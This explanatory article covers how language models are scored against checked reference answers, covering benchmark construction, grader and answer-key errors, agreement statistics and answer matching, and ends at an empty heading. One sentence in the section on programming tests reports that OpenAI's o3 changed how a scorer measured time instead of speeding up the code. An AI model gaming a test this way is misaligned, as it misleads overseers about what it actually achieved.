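# Scoring language models against verified reference data: automated evaluation and interpretability dashboards

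## What does it mean to score a model against ground truth?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code. To measure how often a model's answers are right, researchers use software to compare them with answers that people have already checked, called the *ground truth*. A *benchmark* is a set of questions with checked answers and a rule for scoring the results, which different groups can run on different models. An automated evaluation is one in which no person directly judges whether each answer is correct, according to the definition in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union. People do most of their judging beforehand, when they write the questions and decide which answers are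 correct.

Researchers can also use checked data to test interpretability tools. These tools use the numbers a model computes to infer what it is representing. They make mistakes too, and one way to catch those mistakes is to try a tool on cases where people already know what it should find.

### One question, from dataset to dashboard

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024; Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how they made it. A year later Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it down to 1,000 questions and repaired some of the answers. One question they worked on concerns how many UN Volunteers served across 54 United Nations missions, agencies, funds and programmes in 2019. The question, with everything needed to score it, is an *item*. The answer stored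 with it, 8,282, is the *reference answer*. (In a multiple-choice test the reference answer is also called the *key*.)

The model receives only the question, with no answer options. Here, a model replied in a full sentence that 8,333 volunteers had served. A *grader* then decides whether the reply is right. A grader can be a simple rule or a program, but here it is a second language model, an *LLM judge*, which receives the question, the reference answer and the reply. It labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers *abstention*, when a model declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

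The figure of 8,333 is about 0.6% too high. OpenAI's original instructions to the grader required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure, so the grader marked the reply wrong. Haas and colleagues rewrote the reference answer to accept anything between 8,199 and 8,365, roughly 1% either way, and the new grader marked the same reply correct. They also gave ranges to other numerical items. On the same 1,073 questions, before the final cut to 1,000, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 without any improvement in the model.

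The software can then average the verdicts in more than one way. Wei and colleagues compute the share of all questions the model got right and the share it got right among those it attempted. They combine the two in an F-score, the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two shares divided by their sum. In the 2025 tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, which comes to 19.2% of all questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly everything and got 27.8% of all questions right. Their F-scores were almost the same, 28.3 and 28.2, so the F-score alone doesn't show how different the two models were.

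The results are then displayed on a page called a dashboard. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, reports the percentage of questions answered correctly on its *SimpleQA Verified* page because that is easier to interpret. By this measure, a model that admits it doesn't know scores no better than one that guesses wrong, and worse than one that guesses right by luck. Models also differ a great deal in how readily they guess. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch therefore began adding an instruction to give a single best guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a better measure of what models can recall, but they are little use for judging whether a model declines to answer when it should.

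Besides the overall score, Epoch AI provides a log viewer for most of the benchmarks it runs, where readers can see each exchange with the model and how the grader scored each answer. Stored prompts, answers and scores like these are called *instance-level results*. They can also be used to score a *slice*, a subset of items such as the 22% of SimpleQA Verified questions that ask for a date.

Even when computed correctly, a score of 55% on SimpleQA Verified does not mean that a model gets 55% of factual questions right. The benchmark excludes questions that all the leading models of the day could answer, and it tests models without a search tool. Models that can search score nearly perfectly.

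### What "ground truth" refers to

The phrase "ground truth" comes from remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant measurements taken on the ground, as opposed to interpretations of data gathered from a distance. AI research uses it more loosely. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) use it for the desired output that a test dataset pairs with each input, and they point out that people always help create it. Ground truth is whatever the dataset's makers settled on, which is usually but not always true.

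Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. One of their examples is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers took the labels from a field guide and labelled mushrooms poisonous if the guide listed their edibility as unknown. That rule is sensible for deciding what to eat, but the dataset does not record which mushrooms it was applied to. A program that calls one of them poisonous is therefore scored as correct, even though the guide's experts did not know whether it was.

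In another of their cases, accuracy changed with the choice of labels, though nobody had made a mistake. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on which types of terrain a mission planner needs to tell apart.

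The argument is strongest for categories like these, whose boundaries somebody has to decide, and weaker for questions such as what year a person was born. Dataset builders choose whether to ask that question and which sources to trust, but it has a correct answer, and a reference answer that differs from it is wrong.

Expertise reduces this risk less than one might hope. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid some claims whose status they already knew among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained an inserted error, so the figure mostly reflects how well specialists spotted mistakes in a long and tiring document. When they instead judged evidence that AI checkers put forward, their accuracy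 reached 90.9% after four rounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that the labels in such a dataset should stay open to challenge, and that each score should be tied to a particular version.

### Three reasons why an item fails

When the grader marks an answer wrong, the model may have made a mistake. But the grader may also have rejected a good answer, or the reference answer may be at fault. (A question with two right answers belongs under the last heading, since no single stored answer can do it justice.)

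OpenAI's check of SimpleQA shows how failures can divide among these causes. Wei and colleagues picked 1,000 finished items at random and had someone who had not worked on them answer each one. The automatic grader failed 56 answers, and the researchers reviewed all 56 by hand.

| Where the fault lay | Failed answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person answering | 13 | Gave only the year when the question asked for month and year |
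| The grader | 15 | Rejected an answer that was in fact right |
| The question or its reference answer | 28 | John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015 |

So about three quarters of the failures were not the fault of the person answering. Grader and reference errors would make up a much smaller share of a weak model's failures. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA incorrectly in 2024, and these errors amount to only a few percentage points. But they stay in the dataset as models improve, and for a model that scores 95%, they could account for most of the remaining failures.

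The same faults can also produce undeserved passes. A model may repeat the reference's mistake, or a lenient grader may accept a wrong answer. Undeserved passes can also come from *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. On its SimpleQA Verified page, Epoch AI suspects contamination in one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Undeserved passes are harder to spot than undeserved failures because people tend to investigate failures. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of items are faulty, but they say this assumes the grader passed no wrong answers.

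On longer tasks the effect can be much larger. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive *scaffold* (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps), the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, so some of the gain may come from the scaffold. The company recommends reading the *transcript*, the full record of a run including messages, tool calls and results, because it usually shows whether the model made a mistake or the grader rejected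 a valid solution.

Whether a low score is the fault of the model or the grader can depend on what the evaluation is meant to measure. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions with four options each, so blind guessing should score about 25%. Epoch AI measured 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat. The grader accepted only the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and the model often failed to use that format. This grader is too strict for measuring knowledge of science, but failing to follow the format is a real error if the answers have to feed into another program that expects it.

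### Looking inside the model

An *evaluation dashboard* shows a model's answers and scores. It can show the figure of 8,333 volunteers and the verdict, but not how the model arrived at the figure, such as whether it reproduced a number from its training data or made up a plausible one. An *interpretability dashboard* shows what happens inside the model as it processes text. Readers need four ideas to understand this kind of dashboard.

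*Activations* are the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text. The model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model runs.

A *feature* is a direction or unit inside the model that researchers think represents a concept. A single activation seldom matches a concept people recognise, so researchers look for combinations of activations that become large when, say, the text is in French or mentions a date. They name a feature by guessing what it represents, usually from passages where it was strongly active.

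A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, but this does not prove that the model uses it.

A *circuit* is the set of a model's internal components that together produce a particular behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off or alter its components and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

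An interpretability dashboard's page for a feature typically lists the passages that activate it most and gives its proposed name. Reference data is harder to find for these pages than for an evaluation dashboard, because no source records what a given direction inside a model represents in the way that one might record how many volunteers served in 2019. As a substitute, researchers can have people label texts for the presence of a concept and check whether the feature responds to the right ones, although such labels describe the text and not the model. They can also use a *planted behaviour*, a rule or habit they deliberately train into a model so that they know what a tool should find.

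### Precision, recall and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a dashboard names a feature "dates", and people have checked 1,000 passages and found that 100 mention a date. The feature is active on 50 passages, 40 of which mention a date. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of real cases that are flagged, here 40 out of 100, or 0.40. So the name fits most of the passages that activate the feature, but the feature misses more than half of the passages that mention dates. Accuracy, the share of all passages classified correctly, would hide these misses because most passages have no date. The feature is right on 93% of passages (40 with a date and 890 without), but a feature that was never active would be right on 90%.

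Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the use. The International Network's guide gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates should favour recall, while one that wants to keep out unqualified candidates should favour precision. Wei and colleagues note that in SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered correctly resembles recall, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly resembles precision.

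Both measures take the human labels as given. To judge the labels themselves, dataset makers often have two people label the same cases and see how far they agree. Many teams treat agreement as a stand-in for ground truth, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), partly because anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answers. The raw percentage flatters the labellers, though, since two people who mostly give the same verdict will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

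kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, suppose two people mark the same 100 model answers as right or wrong, agree on 90, and each call 80 right. If they marked answers at random in those proportions, both would say "right" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would say "wrong" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

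Now suppose they again agree on 90 answers, but each calls 95 right. Chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa drops to about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. They never agreed that an answer was wrong, though the grading was presumably meant to find wrong answers.

Kappa still measures only agreement. Two labellers who rely on the same mistaken web page can reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to using agreement as a test of quality. It is one reason they hid claims with known answers among the ones their specialists had to check.

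## How is a reference dataset built and verified?

Agreement alone can't show that a reference answer is right, so dataset makers add other checks, usually in roughly the same order. They decide what the dataset should cover, collect or write questions, make sure each has one answer, attach evidence, have a second person answer independently, settle disagreements and remove faulty items. They then document the dataset, give it a version number and keep part of it private.

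### Writing the questions

The type of question in a dataset limits what we can conclude from its scores. OpenAI restricted SimpleQA to short factual questions because they are easy to grade. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that answers them well also gets its facts right in long texts.

Dataset makers can collect questions that people already ask or have annotators invent new ones. Invented questions reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's questions (2.7%) are about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They attribute this to the annotators' incentives, presumably because near-copies of one question are quick to write.

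SimpleQA's annotators also had to make the questions hard. They tried each one on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. This filter helps separate strong models from weak ones, but it also lets faulty questions through more easily than sound ones, because a model that answers correctly appears to have failed when the annotator's own answer is wrong.

Each question also needed a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the annotators had to ask which city or which company. The answer could not change over time either, so a question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season. OpenAI did not let annotators just add "as of 2023", which it considered contrived. These rules make grading easier, but they exclude many questions that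 matter to people, such as how much a state benefit currently pays.

The annotator supplied a link to a web page that supported the answer. A second annotator later added one to three more, and OpenAI kept only items whose links led to at least two different websites. This gives some protection against a mistake on a single page, but less than it seems to, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 items, and the other website may have taken the fact from there.

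### A second person answers

The second annotator worked without seeing the first one's answer. Someone who sees an answer first may look for reasons it is right. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, gives reviewers more detailed instructions. Before seeing the answer key, reviewers mark every option they could defend and note any missing context and how well they know the subject. Then they see the key and check whether the source supports it. Marking every defensible option exposes questions with two right answers, which a reviewer who picks only one can miss.

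When the two annotators disagreed about an item, OpenAI deleted it. This does little harm if there are plenty of questions, but it discards good ones whenever the second annotator makes a mistake. In the Turkish audit, reviewers made corrections that withdrew some of the answers they had marked on 46 questions. The makers listed 25 of these questions as unresolved, which is more honest than declaring that they have no right answer.

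Deletion is a poor option for very hard questions, because even specialists often make mistakes on them. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post by one of the makers of GPQA, describes how they handled this problem. Two experts in the relevant field tried to answer each question and matched the writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty. The makers then read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives 65 + (0.25 × 35), or about 74%.

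Most evaluations use only the Diamond subset of GPQA. It contains questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. Some of these questions may still be faulty, because an expert can arrive at the writer's answer for the wrong reasons. The NYU post therefore puts the share of sound questions in the subset between 74% and 100%, and its author guesses that few experts agreed by accident.

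One question on quantum computing shows why the share is hard to determine. It contained an incorrect formula and a misused term. The second expert pointed out the term, but the makers revised questions only once, after the first expert's review, so the error stayed. Although the question was faulty, a physicist who later wrote to the makers could still tell that the intended answer was right.

More rounds of checking would have been expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, and experts earned almost $100 an hour. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time: 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of the two experts, and 20 minutes for each of three people from other fields, who tested whether outsiders could answer it.

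A recent model's high score suggests that most of the Diamond keys are right. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the subset's 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 75%. The score is weaker evidence if the model saw the keys in training or learned to predict the writers' mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong keys by comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models, and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On these, the stronger models tended to choose the same option, which wasn't the key. The paper still treats the keys as correct, because people outside the field can't reliably judge them. It suggests that the models may have chosen wrong options that GPQA's writers designed to tempt non-experts.

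Scores on GPQA Diamond are now so high that it no longer separates the best models, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new ones, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Researchers have since built harder sets. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The project drew on over 1,000 specialists and offered $500,000 in prizes. But researchers at the laboratory FutureHouse later concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, as Gabor recounts in *Every Benchmark is Broken*.

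### Removing faulty items

Experts can't recheck every item in a large dataset, so researchers try to direct them to the suspicious ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) ranks questions for review using statistics on many models' answers. A question is suspicious, for instance, if weak models get it right and strong ones get it wrong. Stanford AI Lab reports that across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-ranked questions were flawed. Some answer keys, for example, treated constant percentage growth as linear.

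Language models can also do part of the review. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 medical questions. On nearly all of them, leading models had disagreed or every model had been wrong. Claude chose its own answer before rating the answer key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, rejected it in 125 of the 136 questions Claude had flagged. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two or three points and hardly changed the ranking. No doctor has confirmed the flags, but the researchers released the reasoning behind each one so that clinicians can check it.

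Most of the SimpleQA items left out of SimpleQA Verified, its corrected successor, were not wrong. Haas and colleagues recorded how many items remained after each filtering step.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
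| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources (answers other than numbers) | 1,117 |
| Remove conflicting sources (numbers) | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 removals were for ambiguity or conflicting sources, but they made up 12% of the items that had reached that stage. That is four times the error rate of around 3% that OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA. The two figures are compatible because Haas and colleagues had chosen at several earlier steps to keep questions that three leading models all got wrong, and questions with faulty answers are overrepresented among those. Their test also differed from OpenAI's. They compared the original links with what several search-equipped models found and removed numerical questions whose sources differed from the reference by more than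 5%.

Haas and colleagues did this work themselves and corrected some answers and links. They do not estimate how many errors remain in the final 1,000 questions. SimpleQA Verified is very likely cleaner than SimpleQA, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Four sources of reference answers

SimpleQA's annotators could look up their answers, but for questions with no published answer, dataset makers rely on experts. The reliability of the experts' answers depends on how much time other experts spend checking them. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted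 review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released that June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The earlier reviewers probably missed so many because checking such a problem properly can take almost as long as solving it.

Professional fact-checkers look for original sources, publish their reasoning and correct it when they are wrong. *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (Reuters Institute, 2024) used 79 questions with verifiable answers from fact-checkers. But fact-checkers choose claims that are circulating and doubtful, so a model's score on their questions doesn't show how it handles ordinary ones. Their answers can also go out of date.

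Software can instead calculate answers from a database, such as records of solar power output. This produces thousands of items with little manual work, and anyone with the data and the code can repeat the calculation. However, if the software misreads the records, it repeats the mistake in every item of the same kind. *ClinicalBench* (2026) derived answers from hospital records and had an emergency physician check them on 120 questions. All the reference answers about changes in a patient's treatment were wrong, because the software had not distinguished drugs ordered in hospital from drugs prescribed on discharge. Of the answers about past illnesses, 56.7% were wrong, because the software had treated "history of" a condition as meaning that the condition was over. Since such errors recur across items of the same kind, checking a few items of each kind will reveal many of them.

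For programming tasks, an item can store tests in place of an answer. The grader runs the model's code and passes it if the tests succeed, so it can accept solutions the dataset's makers never thought of. This can work even when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page describes a collection limited to unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify. But tests can be too weak to catch bad code, or so narrow that they reject good code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks checked by people, was meant to reduce the second problem. Models can also tamper with the test. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run faster, and Gabor reports that the model changed how the scorer measured time.

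### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several of Google's Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim. In five months Full Fact counted 39 major errors. In one, several models mistook an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, for a real photograph. The count shows that serious errors kept occurring, but not how often the models were wrong.

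When the reporters asked again after publication, some chatbots gave corrected answers, often citing Full Fact's article. By then, they could in effect look up the reference answer. A correct reply at that stage shows that a chatbot can find a fact check, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot could have judged the claim without one.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the developer API, which differs from what most people use. Google added that some of the models were out of date and that the same claims were debunked when it retried them on its website. Full Fact replied that it can't tell which versions people get in the apps. The objection is reasonable, so the results apply to the models Full Fact tested and not necessarily to the consumer products.

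Full Fact then set up a more systematic benchmark, which it announced in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. For ten weeks its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day. For the first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they went through several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff had written a benchmark answer to each and scored the replies on five criteria:

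- *Factuality*: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- *Transparency*: whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- *Timeliness*: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- *Consistency*: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
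- *Civic responsibility*: whether it is balanced on questions that matter to democracy, avoids spreading misinformation and helps people to take part.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact considers this especially serious where people's rights or entitlements are at stake. Chatbots also credited their sources unevenly. In a handful of cases they clearly failed on consistency, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

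Several models also presented the rules of one UK nation (England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland) as if they applied in all four. A grader can catch this error only if the reference answer covers every nation. For example, if a reference answer on prescription charges gave only the English rule, a chatbot that told a patient in Wales to pay would pass, although prescriptions there are free.

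Asking the same question daily is a good way to find inconsistency, but even seventy answers to it don't widen the range of subjects. With 22 questions, Full Fact can show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make, but not how often they make them across everything people ask. It plans further reports over the next year.

### Records, versions and private questions

Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers along with its analysis, so anyone who disagrees with an answer can say why. An outsider needs five pieces of information to challenge an answer properly.

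A reference answer is easier to recheck if its source is recorded. Haas and colleagues could recheck SimpleQA because each item came with links, though some were dead or irrelevant. The date someone last checked the answer also matters, because it helps show whether a wrong answer was always wrong or has become outdated.

It also helps to identify the annotator who wrote each item, even if only by a code number, so that a researcher who finds that one annotator misunderstood the task can find and check the rest of that person's items. OpenAI released no such codes for SimpleQA, so Haas and colleagues could only infer that groups of similar questions came from the same person.

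The annotators' guidelines show whether an odd label is a mistake or follows from a rule. In the mushroom dataset, for example, "poisonous" included mushrooms whose edibility was unknown, which readers couldn't tell from the labels alone.

Finally, a change log records changes to the dataset since its release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page lists 135 corrected and 12 deleted problems under the date of the update and links to the old version. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable. *Turkish MMLU Pro* therefore left its released test unchanged after an audit, since new answer keys would require a new version and new evaluations. The scoring software also needs a change log, like the one on the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page.

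If a whole dataset is published, models may later train on the answers. Epoch AI has therefore made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public, and it normally reports scores on the rest. But outsiders can't check the private problems, which may be one reason so many errors lasted until 2026.

Keeping a test private also protects it only from those who lack access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns 300 of its questions. OpenAI has the solutions to 250 of these. Epoch AI picked the other 50 at random and withheld their solutions. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 250 than on the 50, that would suggest the model had been trained on the solutions.

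## How is an answer scored against its reference?

A dataset usually stores one reference answer per question, but the question may have many correct answers, if only because a model can word the same fact in many ways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each question a set A of correct answers and describes the grader's task as deciding whether the model's reply R belongs to A.

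If A has only one member, the grader can compare it with R. But A is usually too large to write out. The correct answers to "What is 1 divided by 2?" include 1/2, 0.5, 2/4, "a half" and infinitely many others. The dataset stores at most a few of them, so the grader has to recognise the rest.

### Comparing words

The strictest method is *exact match*, which passes a reply only if it is identical to the reference. Software usually *normalises* both texts first, for instance by lowercasing them and deleting punctuation and words such as "the". If the reference is "The Beatles", the reply "beatles." then passes, but "It was the Beatles" fails even though it is also correct. Normalisation can also let wrong answers pass. Deleting punctuation turns 1.5 into 15, so a reply of 1.5 would pass when the reference is 15.

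*Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit. The software counts the words that the reply and the reference share. Precision is that count divided by the number of words in the reply, recall is the count divided by the number of words in the reference, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the same harmonic mean as SimpleQA's F-score, but here it applies to the words of a single answer.

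Suppose the reference is Albert Einstein's date of birth, "14 March 1879". The reply "March 14, 1879" contains the same three words, so its F1 is 1, although it would fail exact match. "14 March 1878" is wrong but shares two of the three words, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. "He was born in Ulm on 14 March 1879" is right and contains all three reference words, but it is nine words long, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. The wrong date scores higher than this correct answer because F1 gives every word equal weight. Chandak and colleagues note that older measures based on overlapping words agree only weakly with human judgement.

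### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, software can read both answers as formulas and use algebra to test whether they are equal. This test, called *symbolic equivalence*, correctly accepts 2√2 when the reference is √8, which a comparison of the text would reject. But it can also accept a wrong answer when the task requires a particular form. If the task is to factorise x² − 5x + 6 and the reference is (x − 2)(x − 3), a model that copies out the original expression passes because the two expressions are equal.

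For code, the grader can run the program on *executable tests*. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists 3, 1, 2 and 4, 9. Any correct function passes, but so does one that starts from 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. That function wrongly returns 0 for the list −5, −2, but no test uses a list of negative numbers.

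### Multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids the problem of many correct answers by showing the model one correct answer among several wrong ones, called *distractors*. The model passes if it picks the correct answer, called the *key*. To grade the reply, the software still has to find the model's choice in it.

How software extracts the answer from a model's reply can affect the score more than the model itself does. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested one model in two ways on the same civics questions from Taiwan's national examinations. The model scored 20.8% when software searched its free text for an option letter, and 93.9% when it was told to put its final letter in a marked box. In one reply, the search picked out a "W", which was not among the options. The instructions also differed between the two tests, so the gap reflects both the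 instructions and the extraction method.

A smaller mistake in the same project changed the ranking. The prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, a character that Chinese speakers use like "A" to label the first item in a list. Mistral-Large then labelled its answers with characters from that Chinese series instead of A to D. On one subject, 827 of the 828 replies the software could not read were answers labelled this way. The model scored 58.2% and came last in its group. After Huang, Chen and colleagues rewrote the prompt, it scored 83.9% and came first. With the original prompt, the software had failed to read only 17 of 60,389 replies from another model, Qwen3.8-27B. They now publish the share of readable replies next to each accuracy score so that readers can tell formatting failures from wrong answers.

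Even when the software reads every letter correctly, picking an answer is easier than producing one. A model can sometimes pick the correct answer without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to guess the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on part of each benchmark, or on a separate training set if there was one, and tested it on questions not used in training.

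| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained model that saw only the options |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Some of the clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which parts of a eukaryotic cell are missing from a bacterium, and the option marked correct is by far the longest. Another asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin, and the one marked correct is 0, with no unit.

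Attempts to remove such clues have had mixed results. TruthfulQA went from four options to two after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked, but 83% is still far above chance. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU questions, which lowered the chance of a lucky guess but left the trained model's score about the same. GoldenSwag keeps only those questions from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, that models found hard to answer from the options alone. The trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

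Huang, Chen and colleagues ran a simpler check on a second set of questions, about everyday life in Taiwan. The language model that drafted the questions had made option A the correct answer 84% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.9% and always choosing the longest option scored 26.6%, both close to the 25% expected by chance. This rules out these two shortcuts, though a trained classifier might still find subtler ones.

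Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier on each benchmark's patterns. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is below the trained classifier's 41% but still more than double chance. A correct choice on these benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears, although the experiment does not show that models ignore the question when they are given it.

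### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*, which hides the answer options from the model. The model answers in its own words, and a second language model decides only whether the reply means the same as the reference. An LLM judge without a reference has to produce the correct answer itself before it can grade the reply.

The matcher is instructed not to assess whether the reply is true. The reply must contain at least as much information as the reference, so a reply of "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog". A number must be within 1% of the reference, where the error is the difference divided by the mean of the two numbers. The reply to the UN Volunteers question is about 0.6% too high, so it would pass.

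A matcher scores a valid answer incorrectly when the answer means something different from the reference. If the reference for where the Obamas met is "Chicago", a matcher that follows its instructions should mark a reply that correctly names the law firm as wrong.

Chandak and colleagues needed reliable verdicts to compare answer matching with other methods. They started with the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers can be checked for symbolic equivalence with a software library, MATH-Verify. They treated MATH-Verify's verdicts on the free-form answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as ground truth and measured how well each method agreed with them, question by question.

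Their measure was *Scott's pi*, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. It has the same formula but calculates chance agreement from m, the average of the two graders' pass rates:

chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

For example, suppose 50 of 100 replies are right, and a lenient grader passes all 50 plus 30 of the wrong ones. The grader agrees with the truth on 70 replies. The pass rates are 0.5 and 0.8, so m is 0.65, chance agreement is 0.545 and pi is 0.34. Kappa would be 0.40. For the same observed agreement, kappa rises as the two pass rates move apart. This is a drawback when the grader's fault is leniency, so Chandak and colleagues preferred pi.

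| Method on MATH | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as a matcher, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option the model rates likeliest to follow the question | 0.07 |

DeepSeek v3 graded answers far better with the reference than without it. A matcher hundreds of times smaller did almost as well, presumably because comparing two expressions takes much less skill than solving the problem. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice scoring disagreed with MATH-Verify, the model being tested had picked the correct option but could not produce a correct answer without the options.

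Judging each option separately gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the method's pi was only 0.43, because it often passed and failed different questions than answer matching did. Two methods can therefore give a model similar average scores but lead to different conclusions about what it can do, which matters to anyone who reads the individual failures.

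### Answers in ordinary language

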